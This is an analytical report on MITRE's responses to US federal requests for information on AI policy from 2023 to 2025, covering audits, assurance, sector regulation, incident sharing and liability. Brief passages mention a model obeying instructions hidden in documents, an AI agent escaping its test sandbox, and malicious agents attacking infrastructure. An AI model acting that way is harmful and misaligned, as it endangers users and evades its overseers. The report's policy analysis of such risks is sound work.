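# MITRE's responses to US federal requests for information on AI, 2023–2025

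## Who is MITRE, and what did the government ask it?

The MITRE Corporation is a not-for-profit company that runs research centers for the US government. Between June 2023 and March 2025 it sent federal agencies five formal comments on artificial intelligence (AI). The agencies had asked the public how to hold AI's makers and users accountable, what a national AI strategy should contain, and how federal offices should govern and buy AI. After a change of president, they also asked how to keep the country ahead in AI.

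Three federal bodies issued the requests. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House science office. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), also in the White House, writes many of the rules for how agencies run themselves.

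### The company and its independence

MITRE was founded in 1958 and has headquarters in McLean, Virginia, and Bedford, Massachusetts. It mainly operates federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which the government pays for long-term research and advice and outside organizations staff and manage. MITRE runs six. *Work With Us*, its directory of the centers, lists one for the Defense Department (which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War) and one for the Federal Aviation Administration. Others work on health, homeland security and cybersecurity.

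MITRE reported revenue of $2.476 billion in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which its treasurer signed in November 2025. Government supplied $2.458 billion of that, a little over 99%. MITRE spent about $1.24 billion on national security work and about $827 million on civilian work that year, and employed 10,374 people.

Those figures predate the Trump administration's cuts to federal contracting. JoJack (2025), in *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees after DOGE cuts*, reported that MITRE expected to lay off 442 people in Virginia after the administration canceled more than $28 million of its contracts. The canceled contracts were worth about 1% of MITRE's 2024 revenue, but the planned layoffs covered about 4% of its staff. Mark Peters, MITRE's chief executive, explained the difference in Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and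 DOGE efforts take hold* (2025). Some of the layoffs were in work that MITRE expected to lose later, and some were in consulting that it had drifted into over the years and that Peters wanted to leave anyway.

MITRE's core business continued, and the cuts seem to have made the company smaller without changing who pays for it. EnvZone's *$583.9M Air Force Contract to MITRE for Federally Funded R&D Center Operations* (2025), an entry on a site that records contract awards, describes an extension, made without competing bids, to keep MITRE's defense center running until September 30, 2026. In August 2026, MITRE (2026) described a new partnership with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards body, on AI centers for manufacturing and for the security of critical infrastructure.

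That matters for how much weight its advice deserves, because MITRE presents itself as independent. MITRE (2023) told NTIA that it may not lobby, does not develop or sell commercial products, has no owners or shareholders, and does not compete with industry. Parts of this are easy to confirm. For example, MITRE answered "No" to the question about lobbying on its tax return. Replying to an agency's public request does not count as lobbying, which US tax law defines as attempting to influence legislation. In a newsletter, MITRE (2025) added that the law bars FFRDCs from manufacturing products or competing with industry.

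MITRE draws a broader conclusion from these limits, that its teams work with "no political or commercial pressures". The claim about commercial pressure is plausible, since MITRE has no AI product whose sales a rule could affect. But MITRE gets 99% of its revenue from the government it is advising, so its claim to be free of political pressure is harder to accept, and critics can fairly ask whether its advice favors MITRE.

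MITRE also changed how it described itself. In 2023 it wrote of its history of "developing and supporting ethical guardrails to protect people and their personal data". Two years later, under a new president, MITRE (2025) dropped that phrase in its response to OSTP and wrote of helping to "support and accelerate agency missions". This change to an introductory paragraph suggests that MITRE pays attention to what its client wants to hear, though it does not make any of the recommendations wrong.

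MITRE's Center for Data-Driven Policy produced the comments. MITRE set up the Center in September 2020 to bring what it called objective, nonpartisan evidence to policymaking (MITRE, 2020). For the NTIA answer, MITRE said the Center led a company-wide analysis to collect evidence from MITRE's other work. The cover listed Duane Blackburn as the contact. He had also been the contact for a MITRE comment on AI in 2019, before the Center existed.

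MITRE appears to have retired the Center's name, though it has kept doing the work. The Center sent the March 13, 2025 response, but when MITRE (2025) wrote to OSTP again on May 29 about a research plan, the cover gave a government relations address and did not mention the Center. MITRE's current policy page, *Policy and Thought Leadership*, credits "our experts". In April 2026, MITRE (2026) put a new vice president of communications in charge of engagement with policymakers.

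### How a request for information works

A request for information, or RFI, is a public notice in which an agency asks outsiders for facts and advice before it acts. The notice appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, with a list of questions and a deadline. NTIA and OMB called some of theirs "requests for comment".

Anyone could answer OSTP's *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The office promised to consider every comment, whether it held a personal story or technical research. It allowed each person or organization one response of up to ten pages and warned that it would make the comments public. Respondents paid their own costs.

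An agency that issues an RFI owes respondents very little in return. When OMB asked about buying AI, it stated in the Federal Register (2024) that a response would not commit the government to pursue the ideas in it. By contrast, an agency that ignores a serious objection raised during the comment period on a proposed regulation may lose in court. Agencies have no such duty to address responses to an RFI, so MITRE could rely only on its arguments and reputation to influence them.

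Many others responded to the same requests. NTIA received roughly 1,447 written comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). So a match between one commenter's advice and the agency's later policy is weak evidence of influence, since dozens of others may have given the same advice.

MITRE was an old hand at this. MITRE (2019) had advised NIST on technical standards for AI, and MITRE (2022) had advised OSTP on the government's AI research plan. The five comments of 2023–2025 answered these requests:

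| MITRE's answer | Asking agency | What the agency asked | What the answers were meant to feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9, 2023 | NTIA | How audits, assessments and similar tools can show that AI systems deserve trust, and what stands in their way | A report on AI accountability policy |
| July 7, 2023 | OSTP | 29 questions on rights, safety, security, equity, democracy, jobs and public services | A National AI Strategy |
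| December 5, 2023 | OMB | Whether its draft rules for agencies' own use of AI would work | The final version of those rules |
| April 2024 | OMB | How agencies should buy AI: competition, testing, access to vendors' documents, rights over data | A way to bring AI contracts into line with the rules |
| March 13, 2025 | OSTP | Which policies would sustain American "AI dominance" and spare companies needless burdens | The AI Action Plan |

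The requests differed in how specific they were. OMB's *Request for Comments on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management* (2023) contained eight questions about a memorandum OMB had already drafted, including whether the proposed role of each agency's Chief AI Officer (the official responsible for the agency's use of AI) suited agencies of every size. Commenters could propose changes to particular clauses and later check whether OMB had made them. NTIA and OSTP had no draft and asked broad questions, so advice given in reply is harder to trace.

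Commenters could also choose which questions to answer, and MITRE answered 17 of NTIA's 34. OSTP said in its May 2023 request that it would also draw on the comments sent to NTIA, so MITRE's July response to OSTP left out topics it had already addressed.

The requests followed executive orders by two presidents. On October 30, 2023, Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI. This order led to both of OMB's requests. The draft memorandum followed within days, and the order gave OMB 180 days from the final memorandum to bring agencies' AI contracts into line with it. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as Government Technology reported. On January 23 he signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which called for an AI Action Plan. The National Science Foundation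 (2025), acting for OSTP, published the request for advice on the plan.

The questions changed along with the president. In 2023 OSTP wanted to "harness the benefits and mitigate the risks of AI". In 2025 it wanted to know how to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies. Some of the difference between MITRE's early and late answers must come from the change in questions, whether or not MITRE's views also changed.

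### Assurance, audit and accountability

The term "AI assurance" recurs throughout the comments. NTIA had asked for the best definitions of accountability, assurance, audit and related words, and MITRE replied that specialists had not yet agreed on any. It defined AI assurance as "a lifecycle process that provides justified confidence" that an AI system will operate effectively, with levels of risk that its stakeholders can accept. By MITRE's definition, a system operates effectively if it meets its requirements and produces valid outputs. The risks depend on the setting and include risks to safety, security, equity, reliability and privacy.

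In the definition, "lifecycle" means that the work begins when someone designs the system and continues for as long as anyone uses it. "Justified confidence" comes from an international engineering standard, which MITRE quoted by way of a national commission on AI. It means that people need grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. A system that guides surgery needs much stronger grounds than one that recommends films. The definition also says the risk must be acceptable to stakeholders, but there may be no single right level of risk, because MITRE observed that different groups see the same risk differently and tolerate different amounts.

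An audit is narrower. NTIA noted in the Federal Register (2023) that writers use the word loosely, but that it often means an outsider's review of a system at one point in time against accepted benchmarks. According to NTIA, accountability exists only where organizations have to answer for their decisions.

Suppose a hospital buys software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing a dangerous infection. Assurance is all the work of checking whether the warnings are reliable, including trials before the purchase, checks in the ward, a record of missed cases, and repairs when the mix of patients changes. An audit might be one week in May when outside examiners test whether the software works as well for older patients as for younger ones. Accountability determines who must answer if the software misses an infection and a patient dies, and what consequences they face. The hospital could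 pass its audit and still have poor assurance if nobody checked the software again after May. Even with excellent assurance, there would be no accountability if everyone knew how often the software failed but no one faced consequences.

MITRE distinguished less sharply between assurance and accountability. It wrote of "AI assurance (including accountability mechanisms)", which treats audits and certifications as tools within the larger process of assurance. That is reasonable for an engineering company, but it shifts the reply's focus. NTIA had asked about accountability, and most of MITRE's reply concerns how to gather good evidence about a system. It gives much less space to who should be held responsible when that evidence is bad or ignored.

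The definition also changed. In a footnote to the March 2025 answer, MITRE described assurance as "the assessment and monitoring of AI models to evaluate their trustworthiness and risks", and added that it speeds adoption. This version leaves out the stakeholders and refers to models rather than systems in use. The footnote seems to be a loose summary for a new audience rather than a retreat, since in May 2025 MITRE again called assurance an engineering process that covers the whole life cycle of AI-enabled systems, which is close to the 2023 wording.

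### Three ways of using AI

MITRE also told NTIA that "AI" covers too many techniques and uses for a single analysis of risk. It proposed sorting uses by the role AI plays in them, but gave no examples alongside its list of roles.

- **AI as a component of an engineered system.** A car's emergency brake may rely on a model that recognizes pedestrians. The model is one part among sensors, wiring and brake pads, and engineers can test the whole car on a track.
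- **AI that augments a person.** Someone asks a chatbot to draft a letter of complaint, then corrects it and sends it. Much of the risk lies in the reader, who may be too hurried to notice a false statement.
- **AI that acts under its own agency.** A program compares flights, chooses one and pays for it with the user's card. Nobody stands between a mistake and its cost.

MITRE wanted every accountability mechanism to specify the kind of use it was for, because the threats and remedies differ from case to case. For example, a careless letter-writer would not be helped by a track test, nor would a system with no reader be helped by advice to read more carefully.

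The categories overlap more than the list suggests. The emergency brake, for example, also acts without asking the driver. The same language model can draft the letter and book the flight, so the categories sort uses rather than products. Certifying the model alone would not show which of these risks its owner would face.

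## How did MITRE say AI should be audited and tested?

MITRE's main recommendation was that audits should get stricter as the stakes rise. In its June 2023 response to NTIA, it called these stakes "consequentiality", the level of risk of harm from an AI system in its specific context of use. MITRE said consequentiality should determine how thorough and frequent audits are, and whether they are voluntary or mandatory. It named clinical and military decision support as high-consequence uses, where less risk is acceptable.

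Suppose a hospital uses one language model both to summarize staff meetings and to suggest to doctors which drug to give and at what dose. People who attended the meeting can correct a wrong summary, but a wrong dose can kill a patient who never saw the model's advice. Under MITRE's rule, the hospital might choose to check fifty summaries once a year. For the drug advice, the law might require outside auditors to test the system on the hospital's own records before any doctor relied on it, then again every few months and whenever the supplier changed the model. A rule based only on the model would require the same audits for both uses, which would be either excessive for the summaries or inadequate for the drug advice.

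MITRE admitted that standards for rating consequentiality, and for matching each rating to an amount of scrutiny, were "critically lacking". It wanted a method that combined the severity of a potential harm with its likelihood, and that sector regulators could adapt.

MITRE's rule gives regulators a direction but no thresholds. Suppose that at the imaginary hospital, one meeting summary in 20 contains a mistake and one drug suggestion in 10,000 does grave harm. Multiplying likelihood by severity ranks the two uses only after someone decides how many bad summaries are as bad as one gravely harmed patient. The drug advice is the more consequential use if the answer is more than 500. Nobody would put it below 500 here, but many cases are closer. A bank and the people it turns down for loans, for example, would probably weigh a wrongful refusal very differently.

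MITRE observed that AI changes faster than formal vocabulary standards can be written. It suggested that the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, set interim definitions for federal agencies, as it had done for biometrics in the mid-2000s. The council could have set provisional risk levels in the same way, but MITRE did not suggest this.

### What auditors would examine

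For what audits should cover, MITRE borrowed a three-layer scheme that Jakob Mökander and colleagues had published in 2023 for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. MITRE thought the scheme would suit AI systems in general and considered all three layers essential.

A governance audit examines who in the organization is responsible for what, and whether the organization kept a record of how it built the system. A model audit tests the model for technical limits. An application audit examines how the system works in practice among the people who use it. In the hospital example, governance auditors might ask who at the supplier can withdraw a faulty version. Model auditors might measure how often the model invents facts, and application auditors might check whether tired doctors accept its suggestions without reading them. One model audit could serve both of the hospital's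 uses, but each use would need its own application audit.

Mökander and colleagues also argued that checking compliance alone would rarely give enough assurance, that auditing must continue after release, and that external audits are necessary. MITRE endorsed their argument in a footnote. It did not pursue the point about external audits in its main text, although NTIA had asked what internal and external audits were each most useful for.

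MITRE considered accountability tools underdeveloped at both the start and end of a system's life. At the design stage, it wanted developers to explore how a system might affect citizens, commerce and government, and to document the conditions in which the system should work. They could use simulations, tabletop exercises, and impact assessments like those for health and the environment. For the assessments, panels would explain how the system could lead to harm, and their members would include people it would affect.

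MITRE proposed that organizations using high-stakes systems monitor what was and was not working after release, and that the results be used to change the audit schedule. It wrote of "requiring" both the early exploration and this monitoring, but did not say who should impose the requirement.

### Laboratories, sandboxes and assurance cases

When NTIA asked what the government should fund, much of MITRE's answer concerned test and evaluation (T&E), meaning planned trials that measure how a system performs. MITRE wanted new methods for testing systems where people use them. A model may do well on medical exam questions and still fail on a hospital ward. MITRE acknowledged that testing systems in use is harder and more expensive than measuring an algorithm alone.

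MITRE also wanted evaluators to compare an AI system with the process it would replace, since an imperfect system may still be much better than current practice. This is sound, but it adds work, because most organizations don't know how often their current methods fail and would have to measure that first.

Some testing would take place in laboratories and sandboxes, isolated settings where a system's mistakes cannot reach the public. In July 2023, MITRE told OSTP that developers and adopters "need safe harbor" in such places. The phrase is ambiguous, because in law a safe harbor is a protection from penalties. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), which NTIA drew from the comments, recorded that some commenters did want legal relief, in the form of "regulatory sandboxes" where companies could try out products without the usual regulatory risk. MITRE's passage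 is mostly about experiments, and it names no rule that regulators should relax.

An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might also escape its test environment and reach other systems. A sandbox for agents therefore needs strong security, which MITRE did not discuss in its 2023 passages on sandboxes.

MITRE also asked the government to fund red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It wanted red teams to study how adversaries might use new AI to launch attacks and how they might attack AI itself.

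MITRE recommended "assurance cases" to OSTP as a way to present test results. An assurance case is a document that uses evidence to argue that a system has certain critical properties in a specific context. For the drug adviser, the claim might be that it never recommends a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. The evidence might be 100,000 test prescriptions and a description of the software that blocks such suggestions. The argument would have to explain why the tests resemble real prescribing and what happens when an allergy record is missing.

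An assurance case makes reasoning easier to check than a bare test score does. But it is written to persuade, so it needs a skeptical reader with the time and authority to reject it. MITRE said that assurance cases would inform regulators and the public, but did not say who would judge them.

MITRE was investing in AI assurance itself. In June 2023, it was setting up an AI Assurance and Discovery Lab to find and reduce risks early in a system's life. In 2024 it published *AI Assurance – A Repeatable Process for Assuring AI-enabled Systems*, which it cited the following year when it recommended assurance to OSTP. MITRE was therefore asking the government to fund a kind of work it was preparing to do, which is a reason to get independent advice on how much to spend.

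### Sharing failures

Auditors need to know how AI systems fail, but companies have reasons not to tell them. MITRE listed three barriers to audits in the private sector. Companies worry about losing intellectual property or a competitive advantage. They also worry about their reputations if an audit finds problems. Finally, they lack a common language for describing AI incidents, their causes and their remedies.

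As a remedy, MITRE proposed that companies and government pool their data, often through a trusted third party, under clear rules about who may see and use it. It modeled this on Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a collaboration between the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the aviation community. ASIAS combines public data, such as weather and air traffic, with confidential data, such as flight recordings and safety reports from crews and mechanics. The confidential data carries no identifying details. Airlines can compare their safety with the industry's without revealing their business to competitors.

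MITRE has a stake in this example too. It disclosed in a footnote to its July 2023 answer to OSTP that it works within ASIAS as a trusted holder of data. It did not mention this role in the passage recommending ASIAS to NTIA, although MITRE would be an obvious candidate to run an AI version. MITRE also relied on participants for its evidence that ASIAS succeeded, citing the program's own website and an FAA report to Congress.

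The analogy with aviation holds in some ways. A crash can frighten every airline's passengers, and MITRE argued that critical AI failures could similarly undermine trust in the whole sector, so competitors share an interest in safety. Many airlines also fly the same types of aircraft, so they can learn from one another's near misses. Hospitals and banks that build on the same few language models could do the same.

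A plane crash is obvious, but a job applicant may never learn that an AI system misjudged her. Flight recorders produce comparable data across flights, and AI companies have nothing so uniform. Aviation also has a regulator that certifies aircraft and pilots, and government investigators who examine crashes without needing the airline's consent. Airlines share data voluntarily in addition to this compulsory system, which has no equivalent in AI.

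Pooling data also differs from auditing. Removing names helps companies share data and helps the industry learn from it, but nobody can hold a company to account for a failure if the record does not show which company failed. MITRE's remedy would improve safety research but do less for the independent audits that NTIA had asked about.

MITRE shares information about attacks on AI systems through ATLAS, a public knowledge base. It described the program as "reputation-based accountability" in the absence of regulation and reporting requirements. A security team can show its managers a documented attack on a system like theirs and persuade them to fix the weakness before it harms the company. MITRE wanted incident sharing to cover accidents as well as attacks, and to expand over time from security to issues such as equity and privacy.

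That expansion would be difficult, because reputation works best against harms that hurt the company itself. A company has a strong motive to prevent theft of its model, but a weaker one to find out whether its hiring software underrates older applicants, especially if the applicants cannot tell.

### Can audits work without law?

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* covered self-regulation and regulation. In question 1(e), NTIA asked whether accountability practices can have a meaningful impact without legal standards and enforceable limits on risk, and what courts, legislatures and rulemaking bodies should do.

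MITRE wrote a single reply to all of question 1 and did not answer part (e) directly. It called accountability mechanisms "building blocks" of a regulatory framework and urged the government to choose the right one at the right level and time. It did not mention courts.

MITRE's account of ATLAS implies that reputation can partly substitute for law. But MITRE also wrote that AI was already causing real harm, and that the country must adapt its regulation and establish clear guidance and enforcement. It probably thought some uses would need binding rules, but it did not say which uses or when.

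Goodman collected clearer positions from other commenters. The AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, wanted mandatory audits. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommended mandatory adversarial testing of AI systems before release. The Cordell Institute for Policy in Medicine & Law came closest to answering question 1(e), warning that "mere procedural tools" would fail without strong, enforceable protections for consumers and civil rights. The US Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable and OpenAI instead favored voluntary measures.

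The best argument for making audits compulsory is that a company can arrange a favorable audit when it chooses and pays the auditor and decides whether to publish the result. Goodman had earlier helped coin the term "audit-washing" for using weak audits to mislead, and Mozilla raised the same worry in its comment. Requiring audits would not solve this if companies still picked their auditors, so a law would also have to protect the auditors' independence.

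The shortage of agreed standards for AI audits justifies starting with a legal duty for only a few plainly dangerous uses, but it is a much weaker reason to require no audits at all. Opponents can argue that a legal duty might produce expensive paperwork because auditors have little to test against, and MITRE's admission about consequentiality supports them. But voluntary audits have the same problem, and a legal deadline would give companies a reason to help write standards.

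Some critics of industry distrusted audits. Goodman quoted a framework by the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, which argued that relying mainly on audits tends to strengthen the largest companies and overburden small ones. The groups wanted companies to prove that their products were not harmful.

### What NTIA recommended

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), published in March, recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk systems as needed, with evaluations of some systems starting before release and continuing afterward. This was the sixth of its eight recommendations. Alan Davidson, the head of NTIA, gave as examples systems that directly affect physical safety or health, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024). Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024)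 reported that he also told reporters high risk would look different in each sector.

| Issue | MITRE, June 2023 | NTIA, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching scrutiny to risk | Yes, according to the context of use | Yes, according to the use and the system's capabilities |
| Mandatory audits | Depends on consequentiality, with no threshold | Yes for some high-risk systems; some agencies may need new powers |
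| Rating the risk | Experts should develop consensus standards | OMB's draft categories for agencies' own AI are a promising approach |
| Learning from incidents | Shared data, often held by a trusted third party | A government registry of AI incidents |
| Work across sectors | Existing regulators share lessons | A central capacity, in existing or new bodies, supports regulators |
| Consequences of failure | Careless users should face them; little on developers | Regulation, legal liability and market pressure |

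MITRE and NTIA agreed that riskier AI systems should get more scrutiny, but NTIA went further on what should happen after an audit. Goodman described accountability as a chain from information to evaluation to consequences. MITRE gave detailed advice on information and evaluation but little on consequences. Goodman also answered question 1(e) clearly, saying that a voluntary standard can specify how to measure a risk without settling how much risk is too much, so separate legal requirements have to "set norms and compel adherence".

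They also differed over how much a central government body should do. MITRE wanted to rely on existing sector regulators, with a White House office helping them share what they learned. Goodman agreed that accountability should fit each sector, but noted that some regulators lacked the expertise and that some risks cross sectors, as when someone uses a specialized system for something its makers never intended. The law firm blog Wiley Connect's *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation* listed reviewing and certifying high-risk systems before release among the central body's possible tasks.

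Goodman cited MITRE at least four times. Two of the citations are about the role of sector regulators, and the others are about the need for common terms and the slow pace of formal standards. She cited 20 other commenters, but not MITRE, on matching accountability to risk, which was the core of MITRE's advice on audits. The citations show that NTIA found MITRE's answer useful as support, but they are poor evidence that it changed NTIA's views.

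In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued that the NTIA report's focus on regulation would not help the United States lead in adopting AI. She wanted companies to spend their money on developers and engineers rather than auditors and lawyers, and favored voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster.

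### Assurance as a way to speed adoption

By March 2025 the White House was asking how to remove burdens on AI companies, so MITRE presented assurance as an "enabler" in a section on lowering barriers to adoption. It asked for "lean, practical processes with minimal federal footprint". MITRE still wanted standards for auditing AI systems, partly to maintain trust and accountability, and added that openness makes people feel more secure about trying new uses. It did not say in these passages that audits should get stricter as the stakes rise, or that any audit should be mandatory.

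MITRE had already linked assurance to adoption in 2023. In June it wrote that the country needed assurance "to facilitate equitable AI adoption at scale", and in July it told OSTP that assurance could help overcome excessive caution. The 2025 passages on assurance keep the goal of adoption but omit the word "equitable".

MITRE's proposal for sharing incident information narrowed in a similar way. MITRE again promoted ATLAS, now alongside NIST's existing catalog of security controls, and again wanted competitors to exchange information. But it wrote about vulnerabilities and hostile attacks, and did not repeat its call to extend sharing to equity and privacy.

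Careful trials can speed adoption by giving a hospital better grounds for buying a system. But some trials will show that the hospital should not buy it, and assurance will then rightly slow adoption. MITRE's 2023 rule at least implied that a high-consequence system would face a harder test, but in its 2025 passages on assurance, MITRE gives no guidance on when a system should fail.

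## Who should regulate AI, and what should the government build?

An audit changes little unless someone has the power to order it and act on the results. MITRE wanted that power to stay with the agencies that already regulate particular industries, and in 2023 it advised against creating a single new AI regulator.

### The case for existing regulators

MITRE concluded that the government should equip existing regulators to deal with AI, because an AI system's risks depend on how people use it. The regulators of medicines, aviation and banking already know the uses in their own fields and have rules for them. A new agency for all of AI would overlap with those regulators or overrule them, and MITRE told NTIA that such a body "rarely succeeds". The existing regulators would all start from the AI Risk Management Framework, NIST's voluntary 2023 guidance on finding, measuring and managing AI's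 risks, and each would adapt it to its own industry.

MITRE's *A Sensible Regulatory Framework for AI Security* (2023), published the same month, gives the argument in more detail. MITRE expected AI to be part of most technology soon, so an AI agency would have to oversee parts of most industries. MITRE preferred to regulate AI within industries that already have rules. Its example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates some software as a medical device and could extend that regime to AI in healthcare. FDA reviewers assessing a program that reads heart scans would have to learn about AI, but they already know what evidence shows that a heart test works. Staff at a new AI agency would have to learn cardiology, as well as other fields such as lending and air traffic control.

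But in the same paper, MITRE wanted any AI regulation to require an assurance case before a system went into use. It also wanted rules to cover how a system's parts interact, because complex software fails more often through bad interactions than through one broken part.

The weakest step in MITRE's argument is its claim that cross-cutting agencies rarely succeed, for which it gave no examples. The Environmental Protection Agency is a counterexample. Since 1970 it has regulated much of the pollution from farms, factories and cars without replacing the departments of agriculture or transportation.

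MITRE also told NTIA that each rule must come at the right level and the right time. The levels run from voluntary community principles to federal statutes. MITRE urged particular care with the most formal tools, because Congress can change a statute only by passing another. For example, a statute written in 1990 might have required every AI system to list the rules it had followed, as many systems of the time could. That statute would have outlawed today's language models, which have no such list. But MITRE warned that if rules come too late, the problems a technology has created may be almost impossible to fix.

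This advice is good but hard to apply, since lawmakers rarely know at the time whether they are early or late, and MITRE did not suggest how to tell. Lawmakers could partly avoid the problem by putting a general duty in the statute and leaving the technical tests to a regulator who can revise them.

### Models that every sector uses

MITRE's argument works well for the heart-scan program, which has one use and one regulator, but less well for general-purpose models. If a bank, a school and a law firm all rent the same model, and it follows instructions that strangers hide in the documents it reads, the bank's regulator can tell the bank to stop using it. But the flaw is in the model, and the regulator may have no authority over the company that trained it. Someone who uses the model at home to write malicious software may not be in a regulated industry.

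MITRE told NTIA that it favored "some combination" of sector-specific rules and rules for all sectors. It also wanted regulators to share what they learned through a White House office. If a bank's regulator found a flaw in an AI system, it could then warn the other regulators, but none of them could make the developer fix it.

A year later, MITRE went further in *Assuring AI Security and Safety Through AI Regulation* (2024), a memo for whoever won that year's presidential election. It proposed a National AI Center of Excellence to do research and spread lessons among sector regulators. It also proposed an executive order that would make AI systems auditable and require developers to disclose their training data and any foundation model they had built on. Regulators could then at least find out which model a product used. The center would promote and coordinate, but MITRE did not propose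 giving it power over developers.

To counter deliberate misuse, MITRE wanted AI systems to keep records that could show who had used them to cause harm, and it wanted penalties to increase with the severity of the harm. It also called for stronger protection of critical infrastructure, arguing that a malicious AI agent has to break in by the same routes as a human hacker. It opposed limits on access to computing power and on research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

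MITRE gave two main reasons against limits on computing power. The first was that new methods were reducing the need for it. MITRE's example was LoRA, a 2021 technique for adapting a model using less computing power. But LoRA works on a model that has already been trained at great expense, so it is poor evidence that developers could build the most advanced models without vast computing power. The second reason was that limits would be hard to enforce worldwide and could give adversaries an advantage if only some countries applied them. That is a serious objection to a cap, but a weaker one to using computing power only to decide which models deserve scrutiny, as Representative Lori Trahan proposed in the July 2026 version of her FRONTIER Act. That version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever their use, according to her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

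Congress has since moved toward the kind of body that MITRE opposed. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates the change in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. By December, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI, the most advanced models, though none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that sets up evaluations and can block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

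MITRE's objection applies only partly to these proposals. MITRE worried that a new body would overlap with existing regulators, but the proposed one would examine a model before any bank or hospital had it, which is not the job of a banking or health regulator. The FDA could still judge the heart-scan program. MITRE's case for strengthening sector regulators therefore still holds, but its case against a central regulator looks weak where one model serves every sector. Its warning about timing does apply, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the Act's biggest problem.

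### Protection for careful adopters

MITRE told NTIA that people who use AI carelessly should face consequences, but that harsh enforcement would lead others to avoid AI. It proposed recommended decision processes for major or risky uses. Organizations would be accountable for following the process, and those that could prove they had followed it might be protected even if the outcome was bad. MITRE repeated the idea to OSTP a month later, and in March 2025 it asked for legal frameworks to protect early adopters.

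Suppose a company that runs a toll bridge wants a program to look for cracks in photographs, and it follows every recommended step. In trials, the program misses 8 of every 100 dangerous cracks, while human inspectors missed 12. The company adopts the program, the program misses a crack, and falling concrete injures a driver. Without protection from liability, the company might have kept its human inspectors, and more drivers might have been hurt.

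Under US negligence law, people who took reasonable care are usually not liable. MITRE's proposal would also let the company know in advance which steps counted as reasonable care. Company directors have similar protection, since courts seldom second-guess business decisions made carefully and in good faith. But shareholders choose to invest and can sell their shares, whereas the driver had no say in how the company inspected its bridge.

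If the law protects the company, she must pay her own medical bills unless the law makes somebody else pay, such as the program's developer, an insurer or a public fund. MITRE did not say who should. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, although a missed crack may not count as an action. MITRE's proposal would be much easier to defend if it guaranteed compensation for the injured and ended the protection once a company stopped monitoring its system.

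### A national strategy and its Operator

When OSTP asked about a national AI strategy in July 2023, MITRE recommended a planning method and left the choice of goals to the administration. The government would write a vision for AI in the United States, goals that together would achieve it, and specific objectives with deadlines under each goal. A set of values would guide the work. To give an invented example, one goal might be reliable AI diagnosis in rural hospitals, with an objective that 200 of them finish a supervised trial by a certain date.

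MITRE expected the strategy to depend mostly on voluntary work by organizations outside the government's control. To coordinate them, it adapted a design it had developed with OMB for a proposed research center on government effectiveness. The federal government would set the vision, bring people together, and offer data and places for pilot projects. Companies, universities, nonprofits and investors would join through their existing networks. MITRE added the public to the original design to help decide which uses were appropriate and notice when things went wrong. An "Operator" would connect these groups, organize meetings and budgets, hold data that participants could not share widely, and bring the government and competing companies to a consensus.

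A neutral go-between can help rivals cooperate, since they may tell it things they wouldn't tell one another. But whoever sets the agenda and holds the data has a lot of influence over what the group decides. MITRE described the role as "unbiased servant leadership" but did not explain who could replace a biased Operator. It also wanted public input to be representative and based on evidence, because misinformation about AI was distorting people's views. MITRE did not say who would judge which input qualified.

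### Does MITRE recommend itself?

The Operator role fits MITRE closely, and MITRE cited its own work holding aviation safety data as an example. Its other advice also tends to favor MITRE. It told NTIA that its AI Maturity Model, a tool for rating how ready an organization is to use AI, was "very relevant, accessible, and useful". Its 2024 memo suggested a network of assurance laboratories "modeled after" its own. In May 2025, it proposed that FFRDCs like its own serve as "catalysts" for national research challenges. Even relying on sector regulators, as MITRE prefers, would strengthen agencies that already pay it, such as the Federal Aviation Administration.

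MITRE routinely says it has no commercial interests. That answers the suspicion that it wants profits, but a nonprofit still needs contracts and may want to grow. A more convincing answer would be that MITRE recommends these tools because it has built and used them, and that few other organizations have comparable experience. That may well be true. The government could take MITRE's advice and still protect itself by letting other organizations compete for any role MITRE helped design.

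### What MITRE wanted to build in 2025

MITRE organized its March 2025 advice on the AI Action Plan around four areas: partnerships between government and industry, lower barriers to adoption, security, and the workforce. It also described four "levers" the government could use, depending on how mature a technology was.

| Lever | Aim | Some of MITRE's examples | What the government would do |
|---|---|---|---|
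| Stimulate | Make risky early research more attractive | Quantum AI, computing modeled on the brain | Fund research, offer tax incentives, set national challenges |
| Mobilize | Turn research into applications by involving users early | Drug discovery, self-driving vehicles | Support innovation hubs, clarify rules |
| Demonstrate | Bring products to market sooner by showing that they work | Defense planning, medical diagnosis | Provide data, test sites and pilot projects |
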